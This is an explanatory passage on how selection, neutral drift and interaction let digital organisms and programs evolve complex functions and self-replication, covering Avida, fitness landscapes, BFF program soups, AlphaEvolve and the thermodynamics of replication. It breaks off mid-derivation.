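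Much of this bias arises because simple drawings depend on few genes. When the ninth gene allows a single round, the drawing is one vertical line whose length depends on one gene. The other seven genes can take any of their seven values without effect, so 7⁷, or 823,543, genotypes draw the same line. Each additional gene that affects the drawing divides this number by seven. But the bias towards simple drawings persisted when Martin and colleagues fixed the ninth gene, because several genotypes can draw the same picture when lines overlap. They also repeated the contest between two fitter forms, and over a range of fitness values the more frequent form took over first although the other was fitter.

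Most of the drawings Dawkins picked out are complex, and Martin and colleagues estimate that each has only about two genotypes. When forms are equally rare, the number of genotypes cannot explain why one evolves rather than another. Dawkins had trouble retracing his steps to a drawing that resembled an insect because the short routes to it are a tiny fraction of all the routes that mutation offers. Martin and colleagues found that neutral mutations reduce the number of visible changes needed along the way. This makes it easier to assign fitness values to the intermediate forms so that fitness rises at each change. Reaching the insect then depends on the fitness of those intermediates.

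## Digital organisms: complex functions built from simpler ones

Researchers can rerun the evolution of a computer program with the advantages of its intermediate forms removed, which nobody can do with an eye. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time.

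### Programs that earn running time

An Avida organism is a program made of a circular list of instructions, which can be of 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions. Fifteen of them made it copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing when copied, and each new program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid, and each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. A run lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations.

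Programs gained extra processor time if they read in two strings of 32 binary digits, A and B, and output the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic. It gives 0 wherever both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two strings agree. It takes at least five nand operations, for example these:

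| Operation | Function obtained | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| P = A nand B | NAND | 2 |
| Q = A nand P | OR_N (B or not A) | 4 |
| R = B nand P | OR_N (A or not B) | no second reward |
| X = Q nand R | XOR (the strings differ) | 16 |
| X nand X | EQU (the strings agree) | 32 |

All the intermediate results in this calculation are rewarded functions. Rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. A working program also needs instructions that read, move and output the strings. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions, none of them for copying itself. No single mutation of the ancestor produces even the simplest function.

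### Removing the intermediate rewards

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, as the stepping-stone explanation predicts. These populations produced more genotypes, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million in the first 50, because their programs were shorter and copied themselves faster. Both numbers are negligible beside the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions.

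No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each case, and in 124 of 360 populations overall. In the 23 original populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first EQU program could already perform four to eight simpler functions, but each function was missing from at least one of these parents.

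The researchers traced one population in detail. EQU appeared at step 111, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of these 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but selection had already preserved many of the instructions it required because simpler functions used them. Across the 23 populations, EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear, although 16 well-chosen mutations of the ancestor would have been enough.

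One could object that rewarding useful intermediates biased the experiment toward success. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates, and that the failure without them confirms the theory. This is a fair answer, but they also chose generous rewards, which double with every additional nand operation a function needs. The experiment shows how selection uses intermediates when they exist, but not how often they occur in natural environments.

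### Harmful steps that proved necessary

Of the 111 steps to EQU in the traced population, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same lineage. Step 110, however, destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals had this genotype, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed step 110 in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful step.

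Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why this is less surprising in Avida than it would be in most organisms. Suppose a mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. It lasts for about 1/s generations before selection removes it. If a second mutation, arising at rate μ₂, makes the combination advantageous, successful pairs arise at a rate of about

μ₁μ₂/s,

compared with μ₁ for a single beneficial mutation. Pairs are therefore rarer by a factor of μ₂/s. With Avida's mutation rate of 0.0025 and a fitness cost of one half, that factor is 1 in 200. For the bacterium *E. coli*, whose mutation rate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA base, it would be about 1 in two billion.

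Such pairs do occur in nature. In RNA, one mutation can break a base pair and a second can restore it, and biologists use these paired changes in related sequences to work out some RNA structures. But Barton and Zuidema's calculation suggests that harmful intermediate mutations matter mainly where mutation rates are high or populations very large.

### Plateaus with rare exits

Neutral steps were the most common kind on the way to EQU. In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) had already given a statistical account of evolution in which long periods without improvement alternate with sudden advances. They propose that during the long periods a population drifts by neutral mutations across a plateau of equally fit genotypes, until one individual finds a rare portal to a higher plateau. Its descendants then take over, and the drift begins again. On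 the traditional view, a population stops improving because it is stuck on a local peak, surrounded by less fit genotypes.

The simplest example uses strings of 30 binary digits, divided into three blocks of ten. Each block has one correct setting, and fitness is the number of correct blocks. A block with nine correct digits adds nothing to fitness, so selection does not favour partial progress within a block. In one run, 250 random strings reproduced in proportion to fitness, and each digit had a 0.5% chance of mutating per generation.

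Any given block receives about 250 × 10 × 0.005 = 12.5 mutations per generation. If every mutation gave the block a new random setting, one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be correct, so finding the correct setting would take roughly 82 generations on average. When two or three blocks are still incorrect, the expected wait for the first success is about a half or a third as long.

| Present fitness | Strings with this fitness | Estimated wait (generations) | Wait in the run |
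|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 billion | 27 | about 20 |
| 1 | 3.14 million | 41 | about 40 |
| 2 | 3,069 | 82 | about 110 |
| 3 | 1 | – | – |

The estimate ignores that the strings in a population are closely related, and a single run can't test it properly, but it gives the right scale. If only the complete string had earned a reward, finding it by drawing 250 random strings per generation would have taken about four million generations on average. Each plateau resembles the golf course in Levinthal's paradox, but the intermediate rewards replace one search through a billion positions with three searches through about a thousand each.

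The barrier on a plateau is one of entropy, because no step lowers fitness but nearly all steps lead to other genotypes on the same plateau. A fitness barrier becomes much harder to cross as a population grows, but on a plateau extra individuals can only help, as long as they are not all alike. Avida has both kinds of barrier, since its populations drifted, climbed and occasionally crossed a valley.

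Each advance also restricts later changes, because selection now removes mutations in the digits that earned the reward. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen describe a broader family of models in which a block can have several correct settings, each of which opens up different blocks. The setting a population happens to find first then determines which improvements it can find later.

In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the theory, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) write that entropy barriers are generally easier to escape than local peaks but can still hold a population for a very long time. They cite simulations with Dawkins's biomorphs in which 68% of walks ended on a local peak and the other 32% were still wandering after a million steps.

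### Uphill all the way, but too far

A population on a plateau lacks a direction. A population can also have a direction at every step and still need far too many steps. The following example shows how. Take genotypes of three binary digits and let fitness rise from 0 to 7 in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each genotype differs from the next by one digit, so an upward path visits all eight. The last genotype is the only peak, since each of the others has a fitter neighbour. The same construction works for any number of digits d and gives a long path of 2^d − 1 steps. With 60 digits and one step per second, following it would take longer than the age of the universe. But changing the first digit of 000 leads straight to the peak, so a rule that always takes the steepest step would get there in one step.

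Computer scientists have looked for landscapes without such shortcuts. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) discusses landscapes that have a single peak and a short upward path to it from every starting point, but on which some local rules still take exponentially long. In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev, a researcher at Utrecht University, constructed such landscapes on which even always taking the steepest step is a slow way to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues report that in one of his examples, 120 genes acquiring one successful mutation per second would take longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak.

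A stronger result covers every rule that only accepts improvements. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed a landscape in which all upward paths from a particular starting genotype are exponentially long. The landscape consists of a chain of groups of eight binary digits, and no interaction involves more than three digits. Pathwidth measures how closely the network of interactions resembles a line. A pathwidth of three means that a sequence of overlapping sets, each with at most four digits, can cover the network so that every interaction falls within one set.

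Such a network is simple enough for an algorithm not restricted to small improvements to find the best genotype efficiently, so the difficulty comes from that restriction. Simpler networks limit the length of upward paths. If d digits contribute independently, no upward path has more than d steps, and if pairs of digits interact in a network without loops, none has more than d(d + 1)/2. For 120 digits, these limits are 120 and 7,260 steps. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that no landscape of pathwidth two makes all upward paths exponentially long.

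It is doubtful that populations often face such landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues note that nobody knows whether they are common in nature, and that the models greatly simplify evolution. The length of a strict climb is also limited, because selection in a population of N individuals hardly distinguishes genotypes whose log fitness differs by less than about 1/N. With 100 million individuals, a climb of 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, about one for each second since the Big Bang, would have to raise log fitness by at least four billion, which is more than any organism could improve. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's construction, some interactions roughly double in strength from one group to the next. If the steps were smaller than about 1/N, the population would drift as if on a plateau, and the proof would no longer apply. This limit still allows climbs of 100 million steps, which are too long for many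 lineages.

### A rugged landscape that populations can cross

Experiments can now measure complete landscapes, although only small ones. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues studied a gene for an enzyme that *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA bases, which encode three neighbouring amino acids, in all 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. They then grew the bacteria in the antibiotic and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its frequency. They obtained fitness values for 99.7% of the variants, and 93% of those did not produce a functional enzyme.

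The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as if fitness had been assigned at random, and only 74 of them had high fitness. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations that started from random variants and moved by single mutations, favouring fitter variants. Despite the many low peaks, 76.5% of the populations reached one of the 74 high ones, taking only 5.6 steps on average. In simulations that allowed several mutant lines to compete, 73.1% reached a high peak.

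High peaks were easy to reach because upward paths led to a typical one from 69% of all variants. A typical low peak was accessible from only 28 variants. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme. Similar DNA sequences encode these two amino acids, which helps explain why many variants have paths to all the high peaks. Most populations therefore became resistant to the antibiotic, but chance determined which high peak they reached.

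Papkou and colleagues acknowledge that nine bases are a tiny part of one gene. No two variants are more than nine mutations apart, so the experiment cannot show whether paths become exponentially long as more positions vary. It does show that a population can reach the high peaks even when there are many peaks. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports another example, a landscape of 17,765 DNA sequences to which a regulatory protein binds. It has 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 give stronger repression than the natural sequence.

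Srivastava and colleagues also review theory in which having more peaks does not necessarily make them harder to reach. If every genotype has a random fitness, there are very many peaks, but with four possible letters per position, an average peak is accessible from about 53% of all genotypes. Adding even a slight overall slope towards one genotype makes that genotype accessible with high probability. If each position interacts with only a few others, the landscape has fewer peaks, but small groups of interacting positions can block every long upward path.

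Even an accessible peak may attract few populations, because other paths lead elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to measure where populations actually end up:

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × f(peak),

where P is the probability that a population finishes on a peak and f is the fitness of that peak relative to the highest one. Suppose a landscape has two peaks, with relative fitness 1 and 0.5. If 80% of populations reach the higher peak, R is 0.1. If only 20% do, R is 0.4, although the landscape has the same number of peaks. The result depends on the assumed rule of evolution as well as on the landscape, which is an advantage here, since different local rules can reach different peaks.

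### Can selection manage complicated requirements?

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram is much more pessimistic about what selection can do. He treats selection as a random search for programs that satisfy a constraint. Such a search quickly finds good solutions if the constraint is simple, especially if it is continuous, so that small changes bring small improvements. He argues that for more complicated constraints, even a trillion generations would be far too few to find the optimum. He concludes that most features of organisms are solutions that were easy to find and good enough to avoid fatal problems.

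He also argues that intricate patterns don't need selection, because very simple rules can generate them. He often uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all follow the same rule. In one of them, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. The rule is itself a short description of the pattern, so such patterns are compatible with simplicity bias.

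The Avida results support part of the first argument. EQU is not a continuous constraint, since a program earned nothing for it unless all 32 digits of its output were correct. Selection for EQU alone failed in all 50 populations, but when the environment also rewarded simpler functions, selection produced EQU in nearly half the populations within 16,000 ancestral generations. Whether selection can meet a requirement therefore depends on whether the environment rewards functions that share machinery with it, as well as on how complex the requirement is.

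Wolfram's claim about optimality is better supported. The evolved programs worked, but they used a median of 28 instructions for EQU, compared with 19 in the handwritten program. They also reached EQU by indirect routes, and in 20 of the 23 populations the mutation that completed it destroyed at least one other function.

His second argument explains less about EQU. A simple rule can produce an intricate pattern, but an organism that performs EQU must give the right answer for whatever strings it receives. The populations without intermediate rewards had the same instructions and kept mutating, yet never produced EQU. Simple rules may account for the markings on a shell if almost any marking will do, but they do not explain why a structure performs a specific task.

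Wolfram has since given selection a larger role. In Wolfram (2024), he describes a three-colour cellular automaton whose pattern grows from a single cell and dies out after 51 steps. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2025), he reports that complex patterns evolve when one changes such rules one element at a time and keeps every change that does not lower fitness, for example the lifetime of the pattern. Lifetime can increase in stages, so this result does not contradict his earlier claim about complicated constraints, but it shows simple rules and selection working together.

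### When a language model proposes the mutations

When an instruction mutates in Avida, it is equally likely to change into any of the others. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps selection but replaces random mutation with a language model. The model receives existing programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code. An automatic test scores the new versions, and the system uses the better ones as starting points for further proposals.

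One result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, and applying his method twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7² = 49.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model trained on human code, which can change many lines in a coordinated way, so it may reach in a single proposal a program that is many random mutations away. This can remove the need for some stepping stones, because the intermediate versions no longer have to survive on their own. Selection still contributed, since in DeepMind's own comparisons results got worse when the system stopped building on its earlier programs. Results also got worse when it relied only on a smaller language model. Much of AlphaEvolve's advantage over blind mutation thus comes from the model's training, which was itself a local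 search by gradient descent.

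## Random programs that begin to copy themselves

Avida populations usually start from a hand-written ancestor that can already copy itself. Selection requires copying, so it cannot explain where the first self-copying program comes from. To study how one could arise, researchers at Google started with programs of random bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) and did not reward any behaviour.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with a "soup" of 131,072 (2¹⁷) random programs, each 64 bytes long. In every epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte tape. It runs the tape from the first byte, stops after reading at most 8,192 characters, then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. Mutations also change random bytes, at a default rate of 0.024%. Nothing creates, removes or scores programs, and they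 change only when a mutation hits them or running code overwrites them.

The programming language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing when the computer reaches them. The instructions work through two movable pointers, called heads, which both start at the first byte.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
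| `<` and `>` | Move the first head one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move the second head one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Lower or raise the byte at the first head by one |
| `.` | Copy the byte at the first head to the second head |
| `,` | Copy the byte at the second head to the first head |
| `[` | If the byte at the first head is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at the first head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

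Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can rewrite both itself and its partner.

### A program that copies itself backwards

One replicator that arose in the soup has the loop `[{.>]` at its core. The instruction `{` moves the second head back from the first byte, so it wraps around to the last byte of the tape. Then `.` copies the program's first byte there, `>` moves the first head to the second byte, and `]` starts the loop again. After 64 passes, the partner's half of the tape contains the program in reverse order. The program is the same in both directions, so the reversed copy works too. The partner's code never runs, so its content makes no difference, unless the replicator is in the second half of the tape. In that case, the partner's code runs first and may destroy the replicator.

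Such programs are hard to recognise automatically, since many copy only part of themselves or need several steps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore looked for the effect of copying on the whole soup. They defined its high-order entropy as

H − K/n,

where n is the number of bytes in the soup. H is the Shannon entropy per byte, which is highest, at 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. K is the soup's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, which they too estimated by compression. In a random soup, H is 8 and compression saves nothing, so the measure is close to zero. It is also zero if every byte is the same, because then H and K/n both vanish. If the soup consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes all differ, H is log₂ 64 = 6 and K/n is nearly zero, so the measure is about 6. It is high only when the soup uses many byte values and repeats them in the same order.

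In 40% of 1,000 runs, the measure rose abruptly within 16,000 epochs as replicators took over. The researchers traced one run by labelling every byte and letting the copy instructions carry the labels along. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355. Its copying loop stopped at any zero. Zeros then became common in the soup until a different family of replicators took over.

### Was it the interaction?

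Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. They reported that replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only three of 1,000 runs, so the random starting programs were rarely responsible. When they added one handwritten replicator to the starting soup, replicators took over in 22% of runs within the same period. Mutation was also unnecessary, since replicators took over in about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed scheme for pairing programs.

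These results are also consistent with takeovers occurring at a constant rate. At a rate that gives takeovers in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, about four runs in 1,000 would have one in the first 128 epochs, close to the three observed. The short runs therefore show only that the starting soup was not special. A long run also produces up to two billion altered programs, and none of the controls compared interaction with an equally long series of random trials.

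Replicators did not arise in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or negative. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which a replicator needs only 25 bytes, but the soup still looked almost completely random after billions of executions. In both versions, replicators often took over the soup quickly once the researchers had put one in. A version of the language Forth has a one-byte instruction that copies itself into the partner, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly all runs.

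The lengths may explain the difference. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random stretch would match with a probability of 256⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. Other SUBLEQ replicators may exist, but a few billion trials would probably still fail unless they raised the chance by some 50 orders of magnitude.

### Detecting the first replicator directly

In July 2026, two of the original authors and three Google colleagues revised the explanation. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that recognises a replicator before it has spread. The detector places a program in front of 64 random bytes and runs the pair. It then moves the second half to the front, adds new random bytes behind it and runs the tape again, for five runs in all. It starts nine such chains from the same program. The program counts as a replicator if enough of its bytes survive. In each half of the final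 tapes, at least 48 of the 64 positions must agree across three or more chains, and in the first half they must also match the original program.

When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million pairings on average. Each pairing yields two altered programs, so the detector had tested about 5 million programs by then. Knierim and colleagues compared this figure with two kinds of random search. One drew 64 new random bytes for every program. In each round, the other changed each byte of the existing programs with a small probability, then tested them all again.

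| How random bytes are chosen | Programs tested, all bytes new | Programs tested, 1 byte in 100 changed per round |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| Frequencies with which the soup writes them | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| Half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁶ |
| Half of them instructions or the value 64 | 9.4 × 10⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁵ |

Drawing new programs with all byte values equally likely took about six times as many tests as letting programs interact. When half the bytes were instructions, drawing new programs took less than a tenth as many tests as interaction. The value 64 helps further because bytes on the tape set the heads' starting positions in this variant of BFF. Heads that start 64 bytes apart are at matching positions in the two programs, so copying needs no realignment.

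The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, since an interaction changes only about one or two bytes in 100 before a takeover. Slow mutation with equally likely values needed almost 90 times as many tests as interaction. It did better than interaction only when the choice of bytes was tuned. At one change in 200 bytes, making half of the new bytes instructions was no longer enough. So the claim that random mutation finds replicators at least as well as interaction depends on the tuning. The choice of bytes in the soup is already partly tuned, because running programs write some bytes more often than others. With those frequencies, slow mutation needed only about four times as many tests as interaction, which suggests that much of interaction's advantage comes from the bytes it writes.

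Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had found a similar effect in Avida. Among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, 58 could replicate. When they drew instructions with the frequencies found in those 58 programs, another billion trials produced 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many. These frequencies came from existing replicators, which a natural environment would not have before the first one arose. They note that the uneven supply of chemical building blocks in nature could make a first replicator either more or less likely.

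### Rare, but not rare enough to matter

Adami and LaBar also give a way to express how much of a program has to be right. If a fraction P of random programs can replicate and each position has D possible symbols, the information needed is

I = −log P / log D,

measured in symbols. For BFF, P is one in 2.9 × 10⁷ and D is 256, so I is about 3.1. A random program is as likely to replicate as it is to have three particular bytes right out of 64. The copying loop itself has five characters, but it can sit in many places and take several forms.

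There are 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible BFF programs. About three in 10⁸ of them replicate, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴⁶ programs. At that rate, about one random soup in 220 would contain a replicator before any program had run. The number of programs tried is therefore enough to explain the first replicator in BFF. If this explanation is right, random sampling should also find replicators, and it does.

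Replicators are rarer in Avida, but a blind search can still find them. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, or one in 228 million. No program of seven instructions could replicate. Most of the 914 belonged to a few large clusters, within which replicators are linked by changes to a single instruction.

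Replicators come to fill the soup because each one turns other programs into copies of itself, which is the explanation by persistence. Random sampling alone would keep them at three in 10⁸ programs. The copying requires interaction, since programs that never meet cannot overwrite one another. Even with interaction, a single replicator can easily disappear, as most beneficial mutants do in a finite population. The handwritten replicator took over in only 22% of soups. A lineage that survives can spread very fast. If a replicator doubled every epoch, it would fill 131,072 places in 17 epochs. On a grid, where programs meet only those nearby, the time increases with the width of the grid.

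Knierim and colleagues also found that the first replicator in BFF does not have to be assembled from smaller pieces that programs copied earlier. Whenever a program copied neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before, they cancelled the copy if it combined too many earlier pieces or followed too long a series of such combinations. Replicators still emerged, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Replicators also arose when programs could not copy anything and could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, though this took much longer.

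### How far the comparison with freezing goes

The sudden takeover looks like a phase transition. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) describes such a transition using an order parameter, such as the density of water, and a control parameter that an experimenter varies, such as the water's temperature. High-order entropy can serve as the order parameter for the soup, but no control parameter crosses a critical value, because conditions stay the same throughout a run. The takeover happens in some runs but not in others.

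A closer comparison is water that stays liquid below 0 °C until an ice crystal happens to form that is large enough to grow. In *The Emergence of Life as a First Order Phase Transition*, Mathis, Bhattacharya and Walker (2015) argued that a similar transition occurs in a simulated chemistry where chains grow, break up and, if they have at least seven units, copy themselves. Replicating chains were present before the transition but had not taken over. The system had two long-lived states and changed abruptly from one to the other, often after several transitions had started but failed to complete. The waiting times fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if a transition is equally likely at every moment.

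The comparison separates the appearance of the first replicator from the takeover, which *Computational Life* could not do because it observed the soup as a whole. For BFF, it also predicts that if the chance of a takeover per epoch is constant and 40% of runs have one within 16,000 epochs, about 23% should have one within 8,000 and 64% within 32,000. The three early takeovers in 1,000 runs are consistent with a constant chance but are too few to establish it.

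Raising the mutation rate could reveal a transition in the stricter sense. Above a rate called the error threshold, mutations damage copies faster than selection can remove the damaged ones, so replicators should not persist. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used rates far below this threshold. Solé and De Domenico point out that simple models of phase transitions succeed even though they leave out most details of the parts. But how soon a soup produces a replicator depends heavily on such details, as the difference between Forth and SUBLEQ shows. The comparison with phase transitions also does not predict whether replicators will go on to do anything besides copying.

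### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether copying and problem-solving can arise together. They used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs equally among 32 groups, each on its own grid, and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. Eighteen polynomials were linear (such as 2n), ten were quadratic and four were cubic.

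In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of receiving one new random byte. Before a program can interact, the computer tests it on three random inputs between 0 and 15, with at most 512 instructions for each. Outputs count modulo 256. If all three are correct, the program interacts with probability

1 − 0.3k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it used. Otherwise the probability is 0.3. The partner is a neighbour on the grid in 95% of cases and a program from anywhere in the population in the other 5%. As in BFF, the computer joins the two programs, runs them and splits them again. A correct answer gives a program more interactions but does not copy it, so a solution can spread only in a program that also copies itself.

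Over a million epochs, programs that both copied themselves and solved tasks emerged from the random bytes. The first copiers to spread were long chains of paired instructions, one to load two bytes and one to write them into the partner program. They probably appeared first because each pair can write another pair, so a chain can start small. A complete chain fills all 32 bytes and leaves no room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. They were later replaced by programs that used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This kind of copier needs only four bytes, and the number of solved tasks rose after these programs took over.

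The tasks accelerated this change, but LDIR copiers also took over without them. These copiers tolerate mutation better because changes to the other 28 bytes do not affect copying, just as changes to many unpaired bases do not alter an RNA molecule's shape. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, populations with tasks developed a longer copying loop instead. Populations without tasks had not completed that change after ten million epochs.

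The deduction for running time also led many programs to evolve to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early only during the test. The test puts the input, which is usually not zero, in a storage location that always contains zero during an interaction. Some programs used this difference to skip copying during the test, where it wastes time, while still copying when they interacted with a partner.

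### Exchange between easier and harder tasks

Solving harder polynomials required exchanging programs between groups. When all partners came from the same group, no group solved anything beyond a linear task. Results were much better with exchange in 5% of pairings, but worsened again at 50%. Cicala and colleagues also gave the whole population of 524,288 programs one task at a time. This put 32 times as many programs on each task, but these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks.

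Rewarding answers for being numerically close to the correct one did not help. A program whose output is nearly right can still need many changes before it calculates the polynomial, and smoother scoring helps only if small changes to the program can gradually increase the reward.

The order of the intermediate tasks also mattered. The researchers recorded which solved group had most recently passed material to each lineage. They used a common route through these groups to design a sequence of tasks: 2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, and then two cubic polynomials. A population that worked through this sequence did much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that worked through n, n², n³ and then longer cubics. The records do not show which group supplied the code for a solution, but some evolved programs suggest why the second sequence is less natural than it looks. Adding n to a total n + 1 times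 gives n² + n directly, and one program reached n² by doing this and then subtracting n.

A larger experiment with 64 groups evolved a 32-byte program that calculates n⁶ + n² + n in the nested form n(1 + n(1 + n⁴)), which avoids storing each power of n separately.

Programs still solved tasks less often when they had to copy themselves. In a control experiment, the computer did the copying, without errors, and left all 32 bytes free for calculation. Programs then solved each quadratic task in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60% when copying had to evolve. They solved cubic tasks in 21 to 31% of runs, compared with 4 to 7% when copying had to evolve. Evolved copying, however, led to the same solutions from a wider variety of groups, and this difference remained when Cicala and colleagues raised the mutation rate in the control.

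## Driven matter: order kept up by a flow of energy

Replicators filled the program soups because each one lasted long enough to copy itself. Order can also persist without copying if energy keeps flowing through the material, as in a candle flame.

### What the second law allows

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. One part of the system can still lose entropy if the rest gains at least as much, which is how a freezer makes ice while warming the kitchen. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the same heat adds more entropy to something cold than it removes from something hot.

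When a shallow layer of liquid lies between a lower plate at 310 K (37 °C) and an upper plate at 300 K, each joule of heat that passes through it removes 1/310 J/K of entropy from the lower plate and adds 1/300 J/K to the upper one. The net gain is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ J/K, or 7.8 × 10¹⁸ in units of Boltzmann's constant k. The liquid could lose up to that much entropy per joule without violating the second law, but whether it becomes more ordered depends on how it moves.

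If the temperature difference is small, the liquid stays still and heat passes from molecule to molecule. Any blob of liquid that drifts upwards is warmer than the liquid around it, and therefore lighter, so buoyancy pushes it further up. Meanwhile viscosity slows the blob and heat leaks out of it. Buoyancy wins when the Rayleigh number

Ra = gαΔT d³ / (νκ)

exceeds about 1,708. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the liquid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference and d is the depth. The viscosity enters through ν, and κ measures how fast heat spreads. Above the threshold, small disturbances grow until the whole layer turns over in regular rolls or hexagonal cells, each about as wide as the layer is deep. The threshold agrees well with experiments. Because of the factor d³, doubling the depth reduces the required temperature difference to an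 eighth.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures, because they last only while they dissipate energy (turn usable energy into heat). Once the plates reach the same temperature, the cells disappear. Physicists can explain convection in detail from the equations of fluid flow, but they have no general counterpart of the Boltzmann distribution for non-equilibrium steady states, or for systems that have not settled, such as a neural network during training.

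### The least heat a replicator can release

Living things are dissipative structures that also copy themselves. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat that copying must release. The derivation starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks had found for systems in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. Call a complete record of how every atom moves a history, and suppose that the system releases heat Q during it. Then

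P(reversed history) / P(history) = e^(−Q/kT).

A history that releases no heat is as likely as its reverse, but one that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This relation follows because Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. It holds even when an outside force drives the system, as long as the force also runs backwards in the reversed history.

Nobody can follow every atom of a bacterium, so the next step is to group arrangements of atoms. Let I stand for all arrangements that amount to one bacterium and its food, and II for all those that amount to two bacteria. Adding up the histories that lead from I to II gives

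P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨e^(−ΔS/k)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an average over these histories, and ΔS is the total change in entropy. It consists of Q/T for the surroundings and a change ΔS_int for the bacteria and their food. Now, the average of e^(−x) is never smaller than e raised to minus the average of x. Taking logarithms therefore gives

⟨Q⟩/T + ΔS_int ≥ k ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)].

If the change and its reverse are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero, which leaves only the ordinary second law. The less likely the reverse is compared with the change, the more entropy the change must produce.

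Finally, suppose that a replicator copies itself at rate g and that a copy turns back into raw materials at rate δ. Over a short time, the ratio of the two probabilities is g/δ, so

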